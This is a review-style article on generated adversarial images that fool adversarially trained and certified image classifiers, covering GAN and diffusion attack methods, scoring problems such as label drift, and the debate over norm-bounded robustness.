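# Generated adversarial images against adversarially trained and certified image classifiers

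## Background: hardened classifiers and generated adversarial images

A generated adversarial image is a picture that a generative model has made or edited and that an image classifier assigns to a different class than people do. The classifier is usually a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits of MNIST (small scans of handwriting), the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of animals and vehicles) or the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to harden such classifiers against tampering, mostly against changes too small for people to notice. Generated images test whether that hardening still helps when an attacker may change a picture as much as they like, provided that people still recognize what it shows.

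### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial example, in the original sense, is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph of a panda, which made GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, classify it as a gibbon. The picture became the field's stock illustration, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it.

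A norm measures the size of a change to an image. Both the image and the change are lists of numbers. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest absolute value among its entries, and the L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. If an attacker changes three pixel values by 3, 4 and 0, the L-infinity norm is 4 and the L2 norm is 5.

On whole images, a change can stay within the limit for one norm and far exceed the limit for the other. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) uses limits common in the literature for CIFAR-10, which are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels, three colors each). Shifting every value by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit but produces an L2 norm of about 1.74,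 more than three times the L2 limit. Shifting a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 limit but is about 16 times the L-infinity limit. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it includes both the norm and the size of the limit.

The standard way to look for a harmful change within such a limit is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attacker moves every pixel one small step in that direction, pulls back any that has gone past the limit (the projection), and repeats. Goodfellow and his co-authors had taken only one large step. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner point out that the one-step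 method was designed for speed, and that many small steps give better results.

### Adversarial training and certificates

Adversarial training builds this search into the training of the network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

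Here x is an image, y its correct class, θ the network's weights, L the loss, and S the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, for instance all those within a given L-infinity limit. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and in the outer problem, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses PGD to approximate the solution and replaces the original images with the attacked ones.

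To test whether PGD is a good enough stand-in, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks had a robust accuracy (the share of images a classifier still gets right under attack) of more than 89 percent on MNIST and 46 percent on CIFAR-10. Kollovieh and colleagues later tested four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with a stronger attack derived from PGD, and found robust accuracies between 68 and 72 percent at the 8/255 limit.

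All of these figures record searches that found no adversarial image, which does not prove that none exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observe in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that we can say only that a particular attack failed to change such a model's prediction, and that stronger attacks later broke many defenses that had seemed sound. A certified model comes with a guarantee that its prediction for a given image stays the same for every image within a stated distance.

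Cohen and colleagues obtain their guarantee by having the model classify many copies of the picture, each with fresh random noise, and return the most frequent answer. The wider the winning margin, the larger the changes that are guaranteed not to alter the answer. On ImageNet, 49 percent of predictions were correct and guaranteed to stay correct under any change with an L2 norm below 0.5. That limit allows one pixel to change by 127 of the 255 steps of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 4 steps each.

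The guarantee is that the classifier's prediction will not change within a given distance of a given image. The prediction may still be wrong, and the guarantee does not cover images farther away.

### Adversarial examples without a distance limit

Both kinds of hardening presuppose a photograph from which the attacker starts. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave that up, and much of the later work takes over their definition. Let f be the classifier and o an oracle, an idealized judge who names the class that people would name. O is the set of images on which the oracle has a verdict, roughly those that look legitimate to people; T is a set of test images within O; and ε is the distance limit. Perturbation-based adversarial examples then form the set

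Aₚ = { x in O : for some x′ in T, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

and unrestricted adversarial examples the set

Aᵤ = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

An image x belongs to the first set, Aₚ, if it is close to a test image x′ that the classifier gets right, people see the same class in x and x′, and the classifier gets x wrong. The second set, Aᵤ, requires only the last condition, o(x) ≠ f(x), so it contains Aₚ.

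The reverse does not hold. Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign that an attacker makes from scratch, smaller than usual and in another typeface. People read it as a stop sign, but it need not be near any photograph in T.

Dropping x′ makes the correct label harder to establish, though, and much of the later argument depends on this. A norm-bounded example has the same correct label as the nearby photograph, because a small enough change doesn't alter what people see. An image made from scratch has no such photograph, and a heavily edited one is far from its original, so someone has to check separately what people see in each.

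The second definition also doesn't require an attacker, so Aᵤ includes ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) calls such test errors natural adversarial samples and treats them as the strongest kind of unrestricted attack. An error on a generated image is therefore not by itself evidence that an attack had any effect.

### Three ways to use a generator

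Song and colleagues searched the latent code of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is a pair of networks: a generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image, while a discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Their generator also took a class label, such as the digit 7, to set what the image should show. The attack keeps the generator fixed and adjusts a random initial latent code to reduce the sum of three terms. The first falls as the classifier under attack becomes more confident in a wrong class. The second penalizes codes that move far from the starting point; without it, every search for a given class might end at the same image. The third falls as an auxiliary classifier, trained alongside the GAN, becomes more confident in the class the attacker chose. Only the third term is meant to keep the image in that class, and it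 relies on another neural network. Song and colleagues only hypothesized that the two classifiers' judgments would be relatively uncorrelated, and they had people label the results.

Later attacks mostly use diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from images and generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogs eighteen papers that use these models to attack image classifiers, and distinguishes attacks that perturb the latent code from attacks that guide the sampling.

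An attacker can edit a given photograph by perturbing its latent code. The usual tool is DDIM inversion, which runs the cleaning steps backward. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) explains that the latent code then comes from the reference photograph rather than from random noise. In DiffAttack, which Chen, Chen and colleagues present in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), the attacker inverts the photograph part of the way, alters the latent code to raise a classifier's loss, and lets the model clean it up again. If the inversion goes close to pure noise, a change to the code can distort the whole layout, but if it stops too close to the finished picture, there is little room for an attack. Chen, Chen and colleagues warn that uncontrolled edits lose most of what the photograph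 showed, and they add a term that preserves its structure. *SCA* (2024), which presents another attack of this type, also reports that even small changes to the latent code can alter the final image considerably. Limiting the change to the latent code therefore does not ensure that the edited picture stays close to the original.

The remaining method steers the sampling itself. In AdvDiff, which Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, introduced, the model generates an image of a requested class y while the classifier under attack pulls each step toward a wrong class yₐ:

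x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log p(yₐ | xₜ₋₁)

The half-finished image is xₜ₋₁, p is the attacked classifier's probability for the wrong class, σₜ is the noise level at that step, and s sets the strength of the pull. Each step therefore pulls the image both toward what people should see and toward what the classifier should output. Kollovieh and colleagues use the same idea but give the classifier an estimate of the finished image at each step, because an ordinary classifier has never trained on half-noisy images. They can also edit a photograph by adding a third pull toward the original.

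### How researchers score the attacks

Computing a gradient requires the classifier's weights. The attacker computes gradients on one model, called the surrogate, and tries the finished image on the victim. The attack is white-box if these are the same model, and any success against a different model is called transfer. Transfer matters in practice because an attacker rarely has the weights of the system they want to fool. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, avoid the need for a surrogate by sending the victim up to several hundred candidate images per photograph and reading the probabilities it returns.

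Papers usually report the attack success rate as their main result, but they do not all define it the same way. Collins and colleagues generate 2,000 images per experiment and report the percentage that the victim classifier misclassifies. This rate can reach 100 percent even if none of the images shows its intended class, the class the attacker asked for. Against certified models, Song and colleagues first collected images that were all misclassified, then reported the percentage in which people saw the intended class, so their rate can be high even if the search seldom finds a misclassified image.

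The two counts differ because of label drift. Suppose an attacker asks a generator for a 3 and adjusts the latent code until the classifier answers 8. If the change has closed the loops of the 3, the picture is now an 8 and the classifier is right, but the attack is still counted as a success. Dai and colleagues call such pictures flipped-label examples. They consider GAN attacks especially prone to them and note that the attack success rate does not reveal them. Label drift can also affect diffusion models. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that strong guidance toward a competing class can add features of that class to the image.

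Detecting drift requires a human label check, in which people name the class of each generated image. Song and colleagues showed each image to five crowd workers, who could choose "N/A" if it belonged to no class, and took the majority vote. On real MNIST digits, this procedure matched the known labels 99.6 percent of the time. They also paired generated images with real ones and asked which was synthetic, but a flawless image of the wrong class would pass that test. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), an automatic score that many papers report, has the same limitation because it compares the statistics of a whole batch of images with those of real photographs and does not check individual labels. Label checks are easiest when classes are few and easy to recognize, which is why Song and colleagues chose digits and faces, and Kollovieh and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 over datasets with many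 classes that only experts can tell apart.

A fair score also needs an unguided baseline, which is the classifier's error rate on images from the same generator without any attack. Kollovieh and colleagues generated 50 CIFAR-10 images with the guidance toward the wrong class switched off. The classifier agreed with the intended class on 94 percent of them, as did the majority vote of 60 people. On real photographs, the figures were 98 percent for the classifier and 100 percent for the majority vote. The sample is small, but the generator produced some classifier errors and some drift from the intended class without any attack.

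Some researchers conclude that robustness to norm-bounded perturbations does not address the threat that matters. They point to generated images that people still classify correctly but that fool adversarially trained and certified models, and often other architectures too. Others reply that the tests behind this conclusion are weak and that many of the images counted as errors no longer show their intended class.

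## The case that norm-bounded robustness misses the threat

An attacker who can submit any image has no reason to start from a test-set photograph or stay within 8/255 of it, and nobody who deploys a hardened classifier can enforce that limit. Song and colleagues, who use a newly manufactured stop sign as their example, argue that "all inputs that fool the classifier without confusing humans can pose potential security ...". If they are right, robust accuracy and certificates describe a classifier's behavior on only a small part of the inputs an attacker can send.

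### What real attackers can do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this argument at length from the standpoint of computer security in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They surveyed the defense literature and found well over fifty papers that shared one set of rules. The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may change it up to a fixed norm limit, and wins if the classifier misclassifies the result. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who would be bound by these rules.

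Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what each is free to submit. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to preserve the content of the video, but can crop it or re-film it from a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the lower quality. A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that doesn't make the guards suspicious. Spammers can compose anything that carries their advertisement, and some build images from scratch to get past filters. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition can show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of an attacker who is given an image and must change it undetectably. They grant that subtlety can help, since an unnoticed attack lasts longer and is easier to deny, but an attacker who cannot manage a subtle change can make an obvious one instead.

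Papers on norm-bounded defenses often cite the altered stop sign as their practical example, which Gilmer and colleagues strongly criticize. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. The objection also applies to Song and colleagues' version, since manufacturing a deceptive sign is more work than knocking one over. The security argument therefore supports a wider threat model, but it doesn't show that generated images are the attack to worry about most. Generated images are a better fit for image spam and other uploads, where the attacker controls the whole picture and has no original to stay close to.

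Lp norms are also a poor measure of how visible a change is. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change in any Lp norm. Two altered images can also be the same L2 distance from an original while one looks untouched and the other looks badly damaged.

Gilmer and colleagues add a deliberately crude test, the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Any model with a nonzero error rate is vulnerable. They cite eleven defenses that raise the error rate on unaltered images, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and point out that models with these defenses are more vulnerable to the test set attack than undefended ones.

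Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity limit of 0.3 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). Their first attack changed only the background, meaning every pixel more than two steps away from a bright one, and reduced the network's robust accuracy to 0 percent. In a second attack, they drew a straight line at a random angle across the digit, without using the network's weights, and needed a median of six tries to find an error. They did not ask people to label the results, but the background attack leaves the strokes of the digit intact, so label drift is unlikely. A larger norm limit would not have solved the problem, because a limit wide enough to include the altered images would also include images of other digits, which a classifier should not give the same answer.

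Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, helped establish the norm-bounded setting in 2014. According to the paper, he and his co-authors at the time intended it as "a toy problem where evaluation would be easy" and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. The best solutions turned out to optimize the norm-bounded score directly, and they seem not to carry over. The paper notes that Goodfellow disagreed with the paper's other authors on some points. He thought that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. He also defended research on small perturbations as basic research that might later prove useful for security.

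Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of research on attacks against language models, describe norm-bounded robustness as necessary but not sufficient for resisting attackers with more freedom. A classifier that fails under tiny changes will also fail against them. They write that the norm bound let researchers compare methods, but that even this limited problem remains largely unsolved.

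Some researchers still hold this position. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls for a "paradigm shift" away from norm-bounded perturbations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), which presents a way to improve adversarial training, accepts part of the argument. It warns that scores on standard L-infinity benchmarks do not guarantee robustness to other threats and "may give a false sense of security".

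### A contest open to any image

If attackers may submit any image, someone has to decide what each one shows. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest designed around that difficulty, in which the classifier must tell birds from bicycles, a task people find trivial. A defender submits a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The attacker sees all of its code and weights, and breaks it with a single image that every human judge assigns to one class and the classifier confidently assigns to the other.

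The rules in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) favor the defender. A classifier may abstain on every adversarial image, provided it answers correctly on at least 80 percent of a private set of ordinary ones. At least three people judge each attack image, and it is rejected if any of them is doubtful. The bird or bicycle must fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it may not be a toy or a drawing, although a photorealistic rendering is acceptable. Within those limits the attacker can use any method, including photography, 3D rendering, composites made with editing software, and new bird images from a generative model.

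The organizers planned to run the contest with no end date. Each week they would publish the new attacks, and a new defense would have to withstand all earlier attacks to enter. A review board would "stake" the most promising defenses by putting a small bounty on each. The first staked defense to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize pool, and the other half would go to attackers.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how little the usual rules cover. They considered images of 229 by 229 pixels with 256 possible values each, allowed an attacker to change each pixel by up to 16, and calculated an upper bound on the fraction of all possible images that lie that close to one of ImageNet's 40,152 test images. The bound is 40,152 × (32/256)^(229²), or about 1 in 10^47,354. (The paper prints an exponent of 4,494, which does not follow from the formula.) This is weaker evidence than it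 looks, because almost all of the remaining images are meaningless noise. The relevant number is how many recognizable pictures lie outside the limit, which counting pixel values cannot determine.

Before the main contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks: 1,000 images with bounded L-infinity changes, 1,000 rotated or shifted images, and 100 with bounded L2 changes. The scoreboard, in the project's code repository *unrestricted adversarial examples*, gives accuracy at 80 percent coverage, so a model could abstain on a fifth of the images. One small network adversarially trained with Mądry and colleagues' method scored 100 percent on clean images, 19.6 percent on the L-infinity attack, and 0 percent on the other two. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100 percent on every warm-up attack for birds and bicycles.

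That result met the organizers' condition for opening the contest, but it is weak evidence of robustness against attackers who are free to choose their images. Brown and colleagues had warned that defenders could tailor models to the fixed attacks. They had written a "defense" in a few lines of code that stopped both pixel-based attacks by adding random noise and hiding the model's confidence, without making the model any better.

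The two-sided contest seems never to have started. The repository's front page still lists the organizers as checking the December 2019 entry and preparing to launch, and the code was last changed on September 17, 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects. So no defense faced 90 days of attack under these rules, and nobody learned whether generated images would beat simpler methods such as taking many photographs. A separate contest in 2021 used the larger set of ImageNet classes. The report on it, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), reviews unrestricted attacks that need no image generator, including synthetic motion blur and filters that exaggerate detail.

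### Searching a GAN for errors

Song and colleagues ran the experiments on hardened models. They used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator g turns a latent code z and a class y into an image. The auxiliary classifier c is trained on both real and generated images, and training rewards g when its image passes as real and c classifies it as y.

In symbols, the three-part sum that the attacker minimizes by adjusting z is

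L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

L₀ = −log f(target | g(z, source))

L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(source | g(z, source))

The source is the intended class, the target is the wrong class the attacker wants, and f is the classifier under attack. For an untargeted attack, Song and colleagues replace L₀ with a version that uses whichever wrong class has the highest probability under f. L₁ compares each of the m numbers in the code with its random starting value zᵢ⁰. The penalty is zero if a number moves by up to ε and grows steadily beyond that.

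The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count. Song and colleagues set both to 100 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (faces of celebrities). On MNIST, where they tested all the certified models, they set λ₂ to zero in every experiment, so the auxiliary classifier played no part in the search, though it had helped train the generator. Only the generator's training and the penalty on distant codes kept a 3 looking like a 3.

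They also tried a variant with added noise, in which the finished image is

g(z, source) + ε_attack · tanh(τ).

Here τ is a second set of adjustable numbers, one for each pixel value, which the attacker optimizes together with z. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value moves by more than ε_attack, which Song and colleagues set to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets. This variant combines a generated image with an ordinary norm-bounded attack. They point out that replacing the GAN with a "generator" that only returns stored test images gives the ordinary attack alone.

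### What the success rates count

Song and colleagues recruited the five labelers for each image through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. The table gives the results without added noise. The first two models are certified, and the other three are adversarially trained.

| Model and dataset | Success of norm-bounded attacks | Generated images that people assigned to the intended class |
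|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues, MNIST | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Kolter and Wong, MNIST | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% |

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can push their network's test error on MNIST above 35 percent. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Zico Kolter and Eric Wong proved a bound of 5.8 percent against the same attacks for their own network. Both figures are percentages of real test images, including those the classifier gets wrong without any attack.

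The right-hand column has a different denominator because it covers only images that the model had already misclassified, 10,000 for each certified model (1,000 per digit). The published procedure for targeted attacks repeats a failed search from a new starting code until one succeeds, and Song and colleagues do not report how many searches failed. Subtracting 5.8 from 88.8 therefore gives a number with no clear meaning.

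Roughly 8,700 generated images fooled the network of Raghunathan and colleagues while a majority of workers saw the intended digit, and the attacker needed no photograph to make them. This is enough to show that certificates leave many recognizable images uncovered. Song and colleagues say they have not broken the certified defenses, because they tested them under a different threat model.

The digit 1 is an exception. Workers saw a 1 in only 48.3 percent of the images meant to show a 1 and fool Raghunathan and colleagues' network, and in 57.3 percent of those aimed at Kolter and Wong's. Without the 1s, the averages rise to about 91 and 92 percent. A 1 is usually a single stroke, so perhaps the search could not change it enough to fool the classifier without turning it into something else. The digit 7 had the next lowest rate, about 81 percent for both models.

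Against the adversarially trained models, Song and colleagues made 100 images for every pair of intended class and wrong answer. This gave 9,000 images for each set of digits but only 200 for CelebA, which had just two classes, female and male. Each image had already fooled the model, and the figures again give the share that people assigned to the intended class. The PGD figures are attack success rates for untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts, and Song and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly. The PGD figures show how well the models resisted the kind of attack they were trained on. By that measure the SVHN model was hardly robust, since PGD fooled it on 59.9 percent of images. Adding noise barely changed the MNIST result (85.0 percent), raised the SVHN figure to 91.6 percent and lowered the CelebA figure to 86.7 percent.

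Song and colleagues also trained the generator on every available image, including the test sets, reasoning that a real attacker can collect many pictures. The classifiers were trained only on the training sets. For SVHN, the generator had about 630,000 training images and the classifier had 73,257. Some of the classifier's errors may therefore involve styles of digit that were rare or missing in its training data. An attacker could still exploit such errors, but a larger training set might remove them without any new kind of defense.

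Majority votes also hide some disagreement. All five workers agreed on only about half of the images, though this varied somewhat between datasets. Brown and colleagues' contest required a unanimous verdict, so it would probably have rejected many of the rest.

### Modest transfer

Song and colleagues tested whether the images they had made against Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network also fooled other models. They kept only the images that people had confirmed and ran them through five classifiers. The table shows how many each one classified correctly.

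| Victim | Real test images | Generated images | Generated images with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, certified | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong, certified | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

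The surrogate got all of these images wrong, but the other models got most of them right. Without noise, the three uncertified victims lost between 4 and 7 percentage points of accuracy compared with real test images. The certified models lost 14 and 19 points, so certification gave no protection here and may have come with greater vulnerability. The largest drop, 35.2 points for Kolter and Wong's model, appeared only with added noise. That noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3, three times the certified distance, so an ordinary perturbation attack may account for much of the drop.

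People had confirmed the labels, so label drift probably doesn't explain the remaining errors. But the table has no unguided baseline. Digits from this GAN may be slightly harder to classify than real ones even without a search for errors, so part of the loss of 4 to 7 points may not come from the attack. Later attacks with diffusion models, including NatADiff, reportedly transfer much better.

### Why a small change to the latent code might be enough

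Song and colleagues explain their success by extending an older account of norm-bounded attacks. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes using a score that is nearly linear in the n pixel values, s(x) ≈ w·x + b. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With weights of size around 1, the increase is about εn, which can reverse the decision even when ε is tiny because an image has so many pixels.

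The same reasoning applies to the latent code if the score of the generated image is nearly linear in z, so that s(g(z, y)) ≈ w_g·z + b_g. Changing each of the code's m numbers by ε then moves the score by about εm, and m is also large. So a small step in latent space can move an image across the classifier's decision boundary while changing many pixels substantially, putting the result outside any norm limit.

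This explanation assumes that the generator and classifier together behave almost linearly over the whole step, and that the classifier classifies the starting image correctly. It also assumes an ideal generator that produces a legitimate image of class y for every code. That last assumption rules out label drift, so any label other than y must be the classifier's mistake.

In an appendix, Song and colleagues try to do without the ideal generator. They consider a random matrix with m inputs and n outputs whose entries are independent and no larger than K. If each input changes by at most ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

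4εK √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n) + εKm.

The bound shrinks when there are fewer inputs or more outputs. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, whereas an MNIST classifier turns 784 pixels into ten scores. By this argument, the generator should be more stable, so when the two disagree, the classifier is more likely to be wrong.

Song and colleagues call these assumptions relatively strong and say they have not proved the result for nonlinear networks. Adversarial training and certified training both aim to make a classifier less sensitive to its inputs, so a random matrix is a doubtful stand-in for a classifier trained either way. The digit 1 is also a poor fit, because the workers rejected the intended class for 52 and 43 percent of the images meant to show a 1 in the attacks on the two certified models.

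### The prediction about better generators

With a large enough perturbation limit, PGD also fools certified models, so Song and colleagues asked what an attacker gains by using a generator instead. They raised the limit to 0.31 for Raghunathan and colleagues' model and to 0.2 for Kolter and Wong's, where PGD succeeded on 86.0 and 83.5 percent of images. The generated images were harder to spot than the PGD images, but workers still usually picked them out. In side-by-side comparisons with real images, where guessing would give 50 percent, workers identified the PGD images 92.9 and 87.6 percent of the time and the generated ones 76.8 and 78.2 percent.

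Song and colleagues expected the difference to grow, because stronger defenses would force pixel-based attackers to make larger and uglier changes, while better generators would make images that fewer people could tell from real ones. If they are right, diffusion models, which have since displaced GANs in most of this research, should make the shortcomings of norm-bounded robustness plainer by fooling hardened classifiers with images that look like ordinary photographs of the intended class.

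## The case that the tests are weak and the labels change

Song and colleagues expected better generators to reveal the weaknesses of hardened classifiers more clearly. Skeptics answer that a search for errors succeeds against almost any classifier, and an attacker with no fixed limits can raise the success rate nearly as high as they like. Much of this case rests on the standards for testing defenses that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Ian Goodfellow, had helped design the bird-or-bicycle contest a few months earlier, so the two sides are not separate groups of researchers.

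### Every imperfect classifier has unrestricted adversarial examples

A classifier with any test error has unrestricted adversarial examples before anyone attacks it, and finding them takes little skill. Gilmer and colleagues collected cases from Twitter of people fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs in photographs. The cases included photographs of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

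An attacker could find errors in the certified MNIST models without using the gradient, by drawing random digits from a generator and keeping the ones the classifier gets wrong. Raghunathan and colleagues' network misclassifies 4.2 percent of real test digits, and Kolter and Wong's misclassifies 1.8 percent. If generated digits are equally hard, the attacker would find an error about once in 24 draws against the first network and once in 56 against the second. With enough draws, the attacker could collect 10,000 misclassified images for either network. Without a count of failed searches, Song and colleagues' collections do not show that their search did better than random draws.

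A model with a tiny error rate may still be easy to attack. Gilmer and colleagues cite experiments on an artificial high-dimensional dataset, in which an attacker reliably found errors in a model that misclassified fewer than one test example in 100 million. Networks trained on this dataset were close to the greatest L2 robustness that their error rates allowed, so a defense could make them much more robust only by making them more accurate. Nobody had shown that error rate limits robustness as strictly for photographs.

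Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the success rate of an unlimited attack as a check on the attack, not a score for the defense. The rate should always reach 100 percent, since the attacker can turn the image into a real member of another class, so a lower figure means someone has applied the attack incorrectly. They recommend reporting how much the attack had to change the image, or setting a limit and counting any larger change as a failed attack. Norm limits can also be too generous. If every pixel may change by half the brightness range, the attacker can turn any photograph into a plain gray square, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

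In his dissent in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow replies that the one-step gradient attack produces only one image from each starting photograph. These images fill none of the volume of all possible inputs, yet most undefended models get them wrong with very high probability. Errors can therefore be a negligible share of all inputs and still be easy to exploit. By the same reasoning, a search of the latent code that finds errors quickly and reliably would reveal a weakness that test error does not measure. Supporting that claim requires counting the search's attempts and comparing the search with random draws.

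In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained an ordinary network, without any hardening, to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a latent code and calculates the correct label, so anyone who changes the code can check whether the true answer has changed too. After training on 66 million curves, the network classified 98.75 percent of test images correctly. The most damaging attack on the latent code reduced its accuracy to 94.8 percent, while a barely visible change to the pixels reduced it to 12.86 percent.

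The latent-code attack raised the error rate about fourfold, from 1.25 percent on random draws to 5.2 percent. But these errors tended to lie near the true boundary between the classes, and many of the curves also look ambiguous to people. Kindermans and Staats call such errors "somewhat excusable". Their result supports the skeptics, but collections of photographs do not meet the conditions of the experiment. The training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet's, and a program computed every label. With about 33,000 training curves, accuracy was only 89.35 percent, and a classifier trained on too little data may make many errors that people would not excuse.

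### The defenses promised something else

Carlini and colleagues consider a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, to be part of a defense. Without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to test or trivially false. An attempt to break a defense has to keep to its threat model. If the designers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, only an image within that distance of the original counts against that claim. Results outside the threat model can be "important and useful research", since they may show that a defense has little practical use, but they do not break it. Carlini and colleagues cite the work of Song and colleagues as an example, and Song and colleagues agree that they did not break the certified models.

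One of the three reviewers of Song and colleagues' 2018 submission to the machine learning conference NeurIPS raised the same objection, calling the results on certified and adversarially trained models "somewhat misleading" because the models' designers had worked with a different threat model. The reviewer asked for a more explicit statement that the evaluation was not fair, and thought it would be more natural to train the defended classifiers on the generated images than on PGD images.

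Another reviewer preferred the wider definition and saw no inherent reason for an adversarial example to start from an existing image. But this reviewer doubted that larger norm-bounded changes are much easier to notice. The reviewer also wrote that the generated digits looked distorted, while the PGD images looked like ordinary digits on a fuzzy background.

But a threat model can itself be unrealistic. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports successful attacks on seven defenses, argues that threat models should not contain unrealistic constraints. The passage is about the attacker's knowledge of the classifier, but the same reasoning counts against requiring the attacker to start from a test photograph. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues likewise ask that defenses motivated by security assume a realistic attacker.

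So the objection shows that "broken" is the wrong word, but not that norm-bounded robustness is useful. Someone deploying a hardened classifier still needs to know whether it handles generated images better than an undefended one would. Song and colleagues ran their search only against hardened models, so their success rates don't allow that comparison.

### A search for errors also collects drifted images

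An uncorrected success rate includes images whose true label changed during generation, along with the classifier's real errors. The fewer real errors a classifier makes, the larger the share of apparent successes that come from these label changes.

An invented example shows the size of the effect; none of its numbers come from an experiment. Suppose that a fraction d of a generator's images show the wrong class. The classifier correctly identifies what all of these images show, and errs on a fraction e of the rest. The drifted share of the apparent successes is then

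d / (d + e(1 − d)).

The table works this out for 10,000 images with d = 2 percent.

| | Classifier with e = 10% | Classifier with e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted images | 200 | 200 |
| Real errors | 980 | 98 |
| Apparent successes | 1,180 | 298 |
| Drifted share of apparent successes | 17% | 67% |

The more accurate classifier makes a tenth as many real errors, but the attack's uncorrected success count against it is about a quarter as large. A better classifier can even score worse. Another classifier could also have e = 1 percent but assign half of the drifted images to the class the generator was asked for. It would make 100 more errors, yet the attack would have only 198 apparent successes against it, compared with 298 against the better classifier.

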